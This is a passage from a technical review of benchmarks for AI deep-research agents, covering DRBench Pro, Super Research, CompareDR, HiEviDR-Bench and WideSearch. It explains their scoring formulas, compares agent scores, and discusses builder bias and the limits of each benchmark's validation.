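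The breadth of a case is the plain average over its ten branches. Its depth is the same kind of weighted average as d, but over the branches. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth.

A small example has two branches, each with one parent edge and two leaves below it. The report covers one leaf in each branch, but it covers the parent edge only in branch 1.

| | Branch 1 (parent covered) | Branch 2 (parent not covered) |
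|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.60 × 0 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| d | (1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5 = 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Depth | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.667 × 1 = 0.75 | 0 + 0.75 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.375 |

The breadth of the case is (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50. Its depth is (0.75 + 0.5 × 0.375) / 1.5 = 0.625, and its overall coverage is √(0.50 × 0.625) = 0.559. A plain count gives 0.50, because the report covers three of the six edges.

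The difference is small here, but in a real case it can be very large. A full case has 10 edges at the first hop, 50 at the second and 250 at the third. Applying the breadth formula twice shows that the 10 first-hop edges determine 60% of the breadth score, the 50 second-hop edges 24% and the 250 third-hop edges 16%. One first-hop fact therefore counts for as much as 94 third-hop facts. Three imaginary reports show what follows from this:

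| What the report covers | Share of all rubrics | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 first-hop facts and nothing else | 3% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| All 250 third-hop facts and nothing else | 81% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| One complete chain of three facts | 1% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

No real report would look like the one in the middle row. The one in the top row is easier to imagine, and its score of 39% would be higher than those of four of the 16 agents that Huang and colleagues tested. Because the main directions are weighted heavily, a report with an overall coverage of 50% may contain more or fewer than half of the facts. There are good reasons for this weighting, and expert ratings of the reports follow the weighted scores more closely than a plain count.

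### Results for 16 agents

The agents are finished research products, models that use their provider's own web search, or models running in a framework that Huang and colleagues built. Models in that framework can search only a frozen copy of the English Wikipedia. All the reports date from July and August 2026.

| Agent | Search | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
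| Claude Opus 5 | Provider's web search | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | Provider's web search | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | Research product | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Frozen Wikipedia | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Provider's web search | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Research product | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 |
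| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Provider's web search | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 |
| GLM 5.2 | Frozen Wikipedia | 45.34 | 44.61 | 47.09 | 1,599 |
| MiniMax M3 | Frozen Wikipedia | 45.34 | 44.34 | 47.55 | 1,995 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Provider's web search | 44.76 | 40.86 | 50.24 | 3,049 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Frozen Wikipedia | 42.63 | 41.42 | 45.04 | 1,477 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Frozen Wikipedia | 39.22 | 36.96 | 43.03 | 1,380 |
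| Qwen3.8 Max | Provider's web search | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 | 3,091 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Frozen Wikipedia | 36.10 | 35.37 | 37.94 | 859 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Research product | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Frozen Wikipedia | 32.00 | 30.43 | 34.82 | 630 |

Claude Opus 5 leads by 6 points and comes first in 23 of the 24 subject areas, with o3 Deep Research first in literature. Below Grok, eight agents are within 5 points of one another. A score based on 144 cases can easily be off by a point, so the exact order in that group doesn't mean much.

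Grok's reports show how the weights work. They average 1,732 words. If they contained half of the 306 facts in a case, each fact would get about 11 words, and most of the rubrics use more than that just to state the fact. So Grok's score must come largely from facts near the root.

Every agent scores higher on depth than on breadth, probably because the depth formula gives the most weight to an agent's best branches. The ranks are more informative. Perplexity Sonar Deep Research ranks third in depth and eleventh in breadth, while Grok ranks fifth in depth and second in breadth. On a question about Lew Grade, a British television and film producer, their overall scores were similar, at 38.8 for Perplexity and 40.3 for Grok. But Perplexity scored 27 on breadth and 55 on depth, and Grok's scores were almost exactly the reverse.

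Extra material is not penalized, so longer reports should have an advantage. Length and score are only weakly related across products; for example, Perplexity's reports are five times as long as Grok's but score lower. The relationship is clearer within a single model. Huang and colleagues reran the seven Wikipedia-only models on 24 cases with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports roughly in half, and its score fell from 49.1 to 43.3. Gemma, which usually writes about 640 words, wrote 1,035 and gained 2 points.

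The software around a model may matter more than either. On another set of 24 cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the lower half of the table, scored 45.4 in the Wikipedia framework and 57.1 in LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source research program that searches the web. The leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 58.7 on the same cases. In the LangChain program, DeepSeek made 134 searches per case instead of 10 and wrote reports five times as long, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped.

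The ranking depends little on the exact parameter values. Huang and colleagues raised and lowered each of the four parameters in turn, and the rank correlation with the default order stayed at or above 0.997 for breadth and 0.976 for depth. Only changing α reversed the order of any two agents more than half a point apart, and it did so for at most two of the 120 pairs. But all of these variants keep the general shape of the formula. Even with β at its lowest tested value, 0.50, the ten first-hop facts determine half of the breadth score.

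### Do the linked facts belong in a good report?

A link between two Wikipedia articles shows that their subjects are related, but not that a report on a third subject should mention the connection. Claude filters the links, but below the first hop its prompt doesn't include the root, which is the subject of the research. The prompt contains only the title and summary of the article the links come from, that article's depth in the tree and the candidate links. Claude therefore chose 97% of the facts for their relevance to the article directly above them, and wrote the question afterwards. No later step removes facts that the question doesn't call for.

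Huang and colleagues reviewed all 144 questions by hand. They rated every one as worth researching and answerable from public sources, but their criteria did not include whether the rubrics belong in the answer. One of their examples suggests that some don't. In the roguelike case, o3 Deep Research failed a rubric about using predefined seed values to generate large game worlds. Huang and colleagues call this point an "optional technical extension" to the report, but the scoring has no optional rubrics, and this one counts as much as any other in the same position.

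A fact can also be in an odd place in the tree. Procedural generation, in which a program creates a new game world for each playthrough, is one of the defining features of roguelikes. But the tree places it under *Beneath Apple Manor*, an obscure game from 1978, and the rubric requires the report to say that this game was among the first to use the technique. A report could explain at length why random dungeons matter to the genre and still fail that rubric because it didn't mention the game.

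Other projects filter more strictly. The construction prompt in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) includes a rule to delete any node that doesn't serve the question's final goal. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which creates rubrics for training agents, has a model select a small set of leaves from a search tree, write the question from those and ignore irrelevant branches. Experts can also grade importance directly, as in ResearcherBench, which *Autorubric* (2026) describes. AI researchers wrote about 14 criteria per question and weighted each from 1 for "nice-to-have" to 3 for a core finding. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) warns that criteria defined by language models can differ from what experts consider important. DRBench Pro takes its facts from Wikipedia, which protects it against invented criteria, but a model still decides which facts are important.

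*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison, since it also uses Wikipedia but doesn't follow links. Each task's reference is a list of facts from one recent article that has passed Wikipedia's "Good Article" review, so human editors have already decided that each fact belongs in an account of the subject. The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, covered only 30.76% of the facts in a plain count. Agents evidently miss many facts even when those facts are almost certainly relevant, so stray links can't be the only reason for the gaps in DRBench Pro. The choice of reference may still affect the ranking. Perplexity's product covered more of the facts than o3 Deep Research in *Wiki Live Challenge*, 29.2% against 25.1%, but o3 ranks higher in DRBench Pro.

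Huang and colleagues also checked which facts their Wikipedia-only models found but left out of their reports. On 24 cases, they scored the retrieved material the same way as the finished reports. Of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material, 47% were not fully covered in the reports, and the losses grew with distance from the root. Qwen3.8 Max kept 88% of the first-hop facts it had found, 63% at the second hop and 46% at the third. For Qwen3.7 Plus, the figures were 66%, 29% and 16%. Huang and colleagues treat these losses as something to improve, but a good editor would also cut remote details first, and the figures don't show how many of the missing facts a reader would have wanted.

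Agents may also score higher on this test simply for reading Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9 when it could search only Wikipedia and 36.5 with its provider's web search, although its web reports were longer. But the two set-ups also differ in method. In the Wikipedia framework, the model has to divide the question into three parts, research each one and then check for gaps. This should particularly help breadth, where most of the score difference lies. DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better with web search than with Wikipedia, so an agent doesn't have to be limited to Wikipedia to score well. Running the same framework with web search instead of the frozen copy of Wikipedia would separate the effect of the source from that of the framework.

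The weights limit how much irrelevant facts can distort the breadth score, where the whole third hop is worth 16%. They limit this less for depth, where the third hop provides 56% of a perfect score. Since all the agents are graded against the same facts, irrelevant facts cast more doubt on the percentages than on the ranking. DRBench Pro measures how much of a topic's neighbourhood in Wikipedia a report covers, which only partly reflects how complete the report is.

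### Does a test built by Claude favour Claude?

Claude Opus 4.8 chose the facts, grouped them, and wrote the questions and rubrics. Claude Opus 5 then ranked first on the benchmark. There is evidence that models do better on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate test questions, compared the results with those on human-made tests, and traced the advantage to three causes. A model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so wrong answers in the key were the largest cause, accounting for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of questions accounted for 18% and 11%, and writing style for the rest.

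DRBench Pro largely avoids the problem of wrong answers, because Claude had to base each rubric on passages from Wikipedia. The choice of questions is a bigger worry than it was for Yuan and colleagues, whose mathematics problems have the same answers whoever picks them. In DRBench Pro, the agent's main difficulty is working out which aspects of a subject the hidden tree contains. If Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 tend to select similar aspects of, say, the temperance movement, the newer model will cover more of the tree without being better at research.

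Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the effect of writing a test from that of grading it. They had three models translate into English from languages with little online text. When Claude Opus 4 wrote the source texts and an independent program graded the translations, Claude ranked about 0.09 places higher than on the other models' texts. When Claude also graded the translations, its advantage was 0.55 places. In DRBench Pro the judge is Gemini, so Claude doesn't grade itself. For open-ended questions in English, the paper found practically no advantage for Claude, even when it wrote the questions and graded the answers. But those questions had no hidden list of facts behind them, so the result is only partly reassuring for DRBench Pro.

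To test this problem directly, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rebuild the trees, questions and rubrics from the same root articles, then compared four agents on 10 cases. Kimi isn't among the agents tested, so no agent is graded on questions and rubrics written by its own model. To compare the two versions, they divided Claude's lead over each rival in each case by the standard deviation of the four agents' scores on that case, then averaged the results.

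| Agent | Claude's standardised lead, Claude-built | Overall, Claude-built | Average rank, Claude-built | Claude's standardised lead, Kimi-built | Overall, Kimi-built | Average rank, Kimi-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 56.84 | 1.2 | – | 40.20 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.869 | 51.25 | 2.5 | 0.336 | 37.63 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.546 | 46.65 | 3.0 | 0.807 | 34.21 | 2.7 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 1.944 | 44.09 | 3.3 | 1.804 | 25.84 | 3.6 |

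Claude still has the highest average score, but its standardised lead over Grok shrank by about 60% and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol by almost half. Claude and Grok now have average ranks of 1.8 and 1.9, nearly a tie over ten cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude's advantage can persist when another model family builds the test, but that the choice of builder may still matter. That seems fair, although the builder's possible influence deserves more emphasis. The data support Claude's lead over Sonar Reasoning Pro much better than its lead over Grok, and with ten cases and no error margins, chance could explain part of the change in either direction.

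All four scores also fell by 12 to 18 points. Kimi evidently picked facts that the agents were less likely to mention, or wrote questions that gave them less guidance. The 57.04% figure therefore depends heavily on which model built the test, and is useful mainly for comparing agents on the same version.

Other benchmarks have tried the same kind of swap. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests AI tutors, replaced Gemini as the builder with GPT and then with Claude. The resulting rankings of 11 models correlated at 0.925 and 0.943 with the original. Correlations this high could still hide an advantage for the builder, because moving one model three places while the other ten keep their order gives a correlation of about 0.945. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, looked at the builder separately from the other models. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the builder, the 19 judges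 that had never built any material kept almost the same order, and the bias was confined to the builder. If the same is true of DRBench Pro, the order of the other 15 agents is fairly safe and only Claude's rank is in doubt.

Human ratings could have helped here, but the experts rated reports from six agents that did not include Claude or Grok. A larger rebuild would be a better test anyway, and it needn't be expensive, since building the 144 cases, generating all 16 agents' reports and judging them cost about $3,300 in model calls.

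## Super Research and CompareDR: mapping a written report onto a graph

Most research agents write prose, so a benchmark that scores them against a graph needs a way to connect the two. VibeSearchBench leaves this to the agent, and DRBench Pro turns each edge of its graph into a rubric. *Super Research* (Dong, You and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Zhejiang University and Ant Group published in March, has a judge look for every node of a reference graph in the report. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which came out in November and has no reference graph, has a model extract a graph from each report and then compare the reports with one another.

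### How Super Research builds its graph

Super Research has 300 questions in ten fields. One is about how digital health programmes for type 2 diabetes can balance blood sugar monitoring with remote guidance. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini research agent drafted the questions, and senior practitioners and doctoral students then screened them, though Dong and colleagues call the questions expert-written.

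The reference answers also start with AI research. A planning model divides the question into chapters, and an agent investigates them in order, using about 100 search steps and 600 web pages per question. Models then turn the chapter reports into a graph with three kinds of node:

- **Atomic facts** are single statements, each tied to a web address.
- **Key insights** are deductions or explanations that rest on facts or on other insights.
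- **Global insights** are broad conclusions that combine evidence from several chapters. The model is told to write 5 to 15 of them.

A node here is a whole statement, not a person or thing as in a triple, and an edge means that one statement supports another. Experts correct the nodes and edges, using search tools and small programs to check facts and calculations, and work with the model on the global insights.

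One sample reference report is about experimental painkillers that were designed to be gentler on the stomach. Part of its argument, simplified and with the links filled in for illustration, looks like this:

```
The drugs moved the harm from the stomach to the liver    (global insight)
  |-- They protect the stomach                            (key insight)
  |     |-- Ulcer rate fell from 42% to 2.5% in a trial   (fact)
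  |-- They can injure the liver                           (key insight)
        |-- Liver enzymes rose above 5 times the limit    (fact)
```

### Projecting a report onto the graph

An LLM judge decides for each node whether the report contains it, which Dong and colleagues call projecting the graph onto the report. Nodes further from the facts count for more:

```
weight of a fact      = 1
weight of an insight  = 1 + the largest weight among the nodes supporting it
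weighted coverage     = 100 × weight of the nodes found / weight of all nodes
```

In the example, each fact has a weight of 1, each key insight 2 and the global insight 3, for a total of 9. Weights in a real graph can be higher, because insights can rest on other insights.

Logical consistency is meant to test whether a report's conclusions follow from evidence. A global insight counts as supported if an unbroken path of found nodes leads from it down to a found fact. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

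```
consistency = 100 × (supported / found) × (found / all)
              (all three counts refer to global insights)
```

Four imaginary reports on the painkillers would score as follows:

| What the report contains | Plain share of nodes | Weighted coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 40% | 22% | 0 |
| The global insight only | 20% | 33% | 0 |
| The global insight and both facts | 60% | 56% | 0 |
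| The global insight and the whole stomach branch | 60% | 67% | 100 |

The last report gets full marks for consistency although it never mentions the liver, because one complete path is enough. The judge also doesn't seem to check whether the report itself draws the inference. If the edges come from the reference graph, as the definition suggests, a report could state the fact, the key insight and the conclusion in three unrelated places and still get credit.

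"Found" appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, and consistency is the share of all global insights that are both found and supported. An unsupported conclusion therefore lowers a report's consistency no more than a missing one does.

### The exam, the objectivity score and the citation check

Three further measures don't depend on finding nodes. One is an exam, in which a model writes questions from the reference material and another model tries to answer them using only the agent's report. The share it gets right measures whether the report contains usable detail. Some questions are true-or-false or multiple-choice, but the answering model seems to guess rarely, since the systems scored only 11% to 27%.

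The objectivity score covers disputed topics. An auditor rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the report supports each of two opposing positions and compares the ratings with those for the reference. The score is 100 minus five times the sum of the two differences. If the reference is rated 6 and 5 and the report 9 and 2, the differences add up to 6 and the score is 70.

All 12 systems scored between 30 and 37, which Dong and colleagues interpret as "effective baseline safety". That interpretation seems too generous, because an auditor who gave every report 5 and 5 without reading it could never be off by more than 10 in total, so every system would score at least 50. The scores are probably this low because many reports don't discuss the dispute at all and get 0 for both sides. With reference ratings of 7 and 6, that would give a score of 35. The measure may therefore largely repeat what coverage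 already shows.

The citation check, which is not part of the overall score, measures how unevenly a report's citations are spread over its sources and the share of sections in which its most widespread source appears. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result on the first measure and the worst on the second, because it cited a few sources evenly but reused them throughout the report. Neither measure tests whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

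### Scores and validation

The systems are finished research products, two models with built-in search, and five models in a common search framework. The overall score is the plain average of the coverage, consistency, exam and objectivity scores. The table also gives the share of global insights that the judge found.

| System | Overall | Coverage | Global insights found | Consistency | Exam | Objectivity |
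|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 28.62 | 33.15 | 22.70 | 22.92 | 22.98 | 35.43 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 27.04 | 28.26 | 16.67 | 16.89 | 26.50 | 36.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 26.16 | 25.97 | 24.58 | 24.80 | 19.88 | 34.01 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 25.74 | 27.41 | 19.58 | 19.80 | 20.86 | 34.88 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24.55 | 30.09 | 19.23 | 19.41 | 16.79 | 31.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.57 | 24.21 | 15.45 | 15.81 | 16.55 | 33.73 |
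| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.26 | 27.02 | 17.30 | 17.60 | 13.75 | 30.69 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 22.05 | 20.91 | 12.89 | 13.24 | 19.24 | 34.81 |
| o3 Deep Research | 22.04 | 23.44 | 19.65 | 19.90 | 13.66 | 31.18 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 21.91 | 23.11 | 19.77 | 20.04 | 13.60 | 30.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.71 | 15.55 | 13.15 | 13.61 | 11.44 | 30.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 16.84 | 10.47 | 9.90 | 10.78 | 14.72 | 31.39 |

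For every system, consistency is within one point of the share of global insights found. Nearly every conclusion the judge found must have counted as supported, so checking for a path barely changed the score. Consistency is slightly higher than that share in every row, which is impossible under the formula if both use the same data, so the two columns were probably averaged differently. Low consistency mostly shows that the reports didn't state the reference's conclusions, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a reasoning bottleneck.

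Length probably explains some of the low coverage. One graph in the project's viewer has 551 nodes, so a 5,000-word report, about the length of o3's in DRBench Pro, would have about nine words per node. All 12 systems also found a larger share of the key insights than of the facts. General statements are easier to match than exact figures, but a judge that was lenient about general statements would produce the same pattern.

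Experts checked the graphs, but the published tests of the scoring don't compare the judge's verdicts on nodes with human verdicts. In one test of 120 reports, a model removed one to three facts from each report, or inserted one to three missing facts from the reference graph, and Dong and colleagues checked whether the score moved in the right direction. Across versions of the test, the graph scores did so in 57% to 80% of cases, compared with 15% to 22% for an ordinary judge that rated the whole report from 0 to 10. The test favored the graph scores, because the inserted facts were items on their own checklist, while a few facts shouldn't much change an overall rating of a long report. The gap is therefore less surprising than the graph scores' failure to register at least a fifth of the changes.

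In the other test, three different models scored the same reports. Their overall graph scores varied by 1.7% of the scale, compared with 3.0% for ordinary judging. The project's website, *SUPER RESEARCH*, reports the largest gap for objectivity, where the graph scores varied by 1.1% and the ordinary ratings by 7.5%. For coverage, the graph scores varied more than the ordinary ratings, by 4.4% compared with 3.9%. Of the scores, coverage depends most directly on matching prose to nodes, so this matching still seems to depend a good deal on which model does it.

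### CompareDR extracts a graph from each report

Wu and colleagues work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and the Chinese company Meituan. They took 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from three existing benchmarks and collected one report per task from each of nine systems, for a total of 360 reports.

Before scoring, a program divides each report into numbered passages. GPT-5.5 then reads the whole report and extracts three things in one pass:

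- the branches, or lines of research, that the report follows
- its claims, each labelled as a reported input, an assumption, an inference, a recommendation or a qualification
- the relations between claims, which can be support, qualification, rebuttal or synthesis

The model has to cite the passages that each claim and relation comes from. It may not add outside knowledge, and it has to mark any link that the report only implies.

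One task concerns Japan's market for elderly consumers up to 2050. One report argues that total demand could stay stable if higher spending per person makes up for a smaller elderly population, but that the forecast is sensitive to assumptions about income. Its graph might have two premises that jointly support the claim about demand, with the sensitivity to income as a qualification. Another report divides older consumers into groups, such as people living alone who need home care and active retirees who travel. A single answer graph would probably favour one of these approaches. CompareDR instead compares how much each report contributes to answering the question.

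The comparison follows guidelines that people reviewed in advance. For each guideline, a model uses the two graphs to find the relevant claims, and a program retrieves the full original passages. The model then describes up to three important differences, and a judge decides which report is better and by how much. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Another model checks some of the important claims against their cited sources. *ReportLogic* (2026) also assesses how a report's claims support one another, but does not assess external factual accuracy.

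The graph-based comparisons determine about 35% of the total score, covering all of the reasoning and synthesis scores and half of the evidence score. The judge rates each report separately on whether it meets the task's requirements, and it assesses readability from the original text.

| System | Total | Requirements | Evidence | Readability | Reasoning | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
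| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 83.08 | 93.07 | 86.09 | 72.35 | 74.83 | 73.74 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 82.62 | 93.59 | 83.60 | 66.61 | 82.64 | 78.79 |
| Kimi Researcher (K3) | 78.86 | 90.88 | 76.55 | 74.52 | 70.19 | 67.04 |
| Claude Research (Opus 5) | 66.93 | 86.74 | 69.58 | 45.33 | 52.03 | 57.61 |
| MiniMax Agent (M3) | 64.46 | 84.41 | 60.85 | 57.63 | 47.33 | 46.19 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 58.96 | 78.86 | 59.11 | 46.30 | 36.35 | 46.75 |
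| DuMate Deep Research | 56.06 | 82.92 | 50.24 | 44.05 | 35.08 | 37.93 |
| Gemini Deep Research (3.7 Flash) | 51.22 | 81.25 | 46.11 | 33.42 | 35.51 | 27.73 |
| Qwen Deep Research (3.8 Max) | 38.45 | 70.18 | 39.60 | 12.44 | 16.05 | 14.22 |

There is reason for some caution about LongCat's second place. LongCat is Meituan's own system, and CompareDR's first four authors also worked on it. Its total was only 68.77 in an earlier, otherwise similar set of reports from seven systems, which Wu and colleagues used for most of their validation. The other six systems' totals differ by less than 1.5 points between the two sets. LongCat's score for meeting requirements also rose, from 89.94 to 93.59. The judge scores each report separately on requirements, so adding two competitors can't have changed that score, and the main table must contain different LongCat reports. People compared reports only from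 the earlier set.

### Does the extracted graph improve the judgments?

One member of the project team compared 80 pairs of reports without seeing CompareDR's verdicts. It agreed with this reviewer on 69 pairs, or 86.25%. To test the graph, Wu and colleagues replaced it with short summaries of each block of text, which were also linked to the original passages.

| Method | Pairs in agreement with the reviewer | Agreement |
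|---|---|---|
| CompareDR with graphs | 69 of 80 | 86.25% |
| CompareDR with summaries | 67 of 80 | 83.75% |
| One judge reading both reports directly | 67 of 80 | 83.75% |

A difference of two pairs is too small to show that the graph helps. The summary version also left the source checks out of the final content comparisons. This probably mattered little, since removing the checks' effect on scores from the full system left agreement at 69 pairs. The simplest method, a single judge with both reports and no graph, did as well as the summary version. The 95% interval for its difference from the full system runs from 3.75 points in the judge's favour to 8.75 points against it.

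In a second, larger experiment, Wu and colleagues had a model make 40 reports better, 40 worse and 40 different but equally good, and people confirmed the results. They tested whether CompareDR recognised the change in the specific quality that each edit targeted. It was right in 70 of 123 judgments, while a version that rated each report separately was right in 50. But 15 of those 20 extra correct answers were about readability, which doesn't use the graph. On evidence, reasoning and synthesis combined, CompareDR was right in 48 of 96 judgments and the simpler version in 43. That difference of five could come from comparing reports side by side rather than from the graph.

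The extra work takes many tokens. The recorded model calls for the main evaluation used 688 million, or about 1.9 million per report. The graph makes verdicts easier to inspect because readers can trace them to particular passages, but summaries linked to passages offer much of the same benefit.

### Missed claims and missing references

An evaluator that extracts a graph can miss a claim, merge two different claims, or add a connection that the report didn't make. The evaluator's mistake then lowers the agent's score. If the next step compared the extracted graph with a fixed answer, a missed claim would lower recall and an invented one would lower precision.

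CompareDR limits this damage in two ways. It instructs the model that a claim missing from the graph may still be in the report, and lets the model request any section that the graph seems to have missed. It also extracts all the graphs the same way, so an error that affects every report equally shouldn't change which one wins. Errors that depend on a report's style could still matter, for instance if the extractor handled long tables worse than paragraphs.

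Measuring such errors takes a lot of human work. For *DEER* (2025), another benchmark for research reports, evaluators went through two reports sentence by sentence and identified 728 claims to measure how many an extraction model found. CompareDR has 360 graphs, and its human comparisons test the final preferences, which can be right even when a graph is wrong. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) argues that a graph built from a model's output doesn't guarantee truth, so evaluators should measure how faithful the graph is.

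Projection looks for known statements in a report, which may be easier than extracting statements from it. *GRID* (2026), which evaluates graphs that models extract from cybersecurity texts, offers some evidence for this. Three reviewers agreed with an LLM judge on 91.4% of its recall verdicts but only 80.6% of its precision verdicts. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts when they confirmed or rejected them, which may have raised both figures.

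Projection ignores everything outside the reference. According to the sample report on painkillers, the drugs failed because of liver damage and competition from cheap generic medicines. If an agent found good evidence that poor trial design was the main cause, that conclusion would earn nothing in Super Research, and the agent would also lose the heavily weighted points for the conclusions it rejected. A fact missing from the reference is a smaller problem, because facts have the lowest weight and experts are less likely to disagree about them. An agent could also add fifty invented claims to a report without lowering its coverage or consistency.

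CompareDR can detect a new argument or an unsupported claim because it starts from what the reports contain. But comparing two reports won't reveal an important point that both leave out, so CompareDR relies on a separate list of task requirements to find such omissions.

### HiEviDR-Bench follows the evidence through stages

The reference graph in *HiEviDR-Bench* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) resembles the one in Super Research, with evidence supporting claims and claims supporting one conclusion. The benchmark avoids part of the matching problem by using a closed collection of Wikipedia text, research papers and images. Each item has an identifier, and the agent must cite the items it uses, so a program can compare the citations with the evidence in the graph.

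A model builds each graph from 10 to 25 related items and then writes a question that requires combining them. Automatic checks and human review reduced 30,000 candidates to 2,000 questions. Two annotators judged 97.3% of the graphs acceptable.

A report can get up to 20 points for each of five things: quality, finding the evidence, citing it, building claims and answering the question. It gets citation points only if it cites at least one relevant item, claim points only if the cited evidence supports the claims, and answer points only if all the required claims are supported. Failing any of these conditions also sets all later scores to zero.

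The best of the 16 models, Grok 4.5 with several rounds of search, scored as follows:

| Stage (maximum 20) | Wikipedia questions | Research paper questions |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 19.00 | 18.90 |
| Finding evidence | 9.87 | 6.76 |
| Citations | 9.21 | 4.52 |
| Claims | 5.40 | 3.62 |
| Answer | 2.94 | 1.17 |

A report with a correct answer gets no credit for it if one required claim lacks the right citation, so the decline doesn't mean that Grok's answers were nearly all wrong. If the judge wrongly fails a report at an early gate, the agent also loses every later score. No model passed the answer gate in more than 11.5% of cases. Grok's average answer score is about 2.1, so the reports that passed must have earned roughly 90% of the available points.

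## WideSearch and LiveDRBench: tables and claim lists as reference answers

ByteDance's *WideSearch* uses a table as its reference answer instead of a graph, and Microsoft's LiveDRBench uses a list of claims with supporting details under each one. Both formats are easier to score than a graph. Writing the same facts in all three formats shows the benefits and drawbacks of using a graph.

### WideSearch tells the agent which columns to fill

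WideSearch has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, which Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed from real user queries. In one task, the agent must list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025. The prompt specifies the columns (date, concert name, country, city and venue) and the date format, so the agent only has to find the rows. The reference table has 533 rows. The average reference table has about 940 cells for English tasks and 2,000 for Chinese ones. People who worked through 100 of the tasks spent an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages on each.

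Grading has three steps:

1. A program checks that the answer is a valid table with the right columns. If it isn't, the score is zero. Small differences in the column names are allowed.
2. The program aligns the rows by a key, which is the column or group of columns that identifies each row. For the concerts, the key is the date. A language model first matches different spellings of the same key.
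3. Within each pair of aligned rows, the program compares the cells by a rule chosen for that column. The rule can be an exact match, a number within a tolerance, a date, a web address, or a verdict from an LLM judge, by default GPT-4.1.

In the concert task, the judge checks only the cities and venues. Countries have to match exactly, so if the reference had "United States" and an agent wrote "USA", every American concert would presumably have one cell marked wrong. An error in a key column, such as the date, loses the whole row, because the row then matches nothing in the reference and even a correct city and venue get no credit.

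The fixed format also limits which systems can be tested. Wong and colleagues left out dedicated deep research products because these tended to write long reports with several tables instead of the one table requested.

### Cells, rows and whole tables

WideSearch reports three scores. Item F1 scores individual cells. Row F1 scores whole rows, and a row counts as correct only if every cell in it is correct. The success rate is the share of tasks with a perfect table.

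Item F1 can overstate how much an agent has found. Another task is to find the minimum grades that civil engineering master's programmes require at the eight Ivy League universities and Australia's Group of Eight. The columns are country, university, alliance and minimum grade. An agent that knows the members of the two groups can fill in the first three columns without looking up any admission rules. If it got all 16 grades wrong, it would still have an item F1 of 75%, but its row F1 would be zero. In an actual run, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Harvard a minimum grade that it had found on the University of Houston's website, while the other three cells in that row were correct. *Table-as-Search* (2026) adds a separate score for the column of entities, which helps to distinguish finding the right universities from finding information about them.

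The success rate has the opposite problem. An agent that got each cell right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would get every cell of a 940-cell table right only 39% of the time.

| System | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents (2025) | 5.1 | 37.8 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents (2025) | 3.6 | 38.5 | 62.2 |
| SearchOS-V1 (2026) | – | 56.5 | 80.3 |
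| Kimi K2.6 (2026) | – | – | 80.8 |
| Qwen3.8 (2026) | – | – | 81.9 |
| One person working alone | 20.0 | 69.2 | 82.4 |

The 2026 conference version of the WideSearch paper gives the best success rate as 7% instead of 5%. The human figures come from ten people who did two tasks each and could use any tools, including AI assistants. A success rate of 20% therefore means four perfect tables out of 20, so the human averages are rough.

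The best systems of 2026 are about level with one person on item F1 but may still be behind on complete rows. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that scores 2 points below the human item F1 but 13 points below the human row F1. The model cards for Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 each give a single WideSearch score, which is item F1 for Kimi and probably for Qwen too. Because Kimi's score is item F1, part of the gap between its WideSearch and VibeSearchBench scores may come from cells whose values are nearly given in the question.

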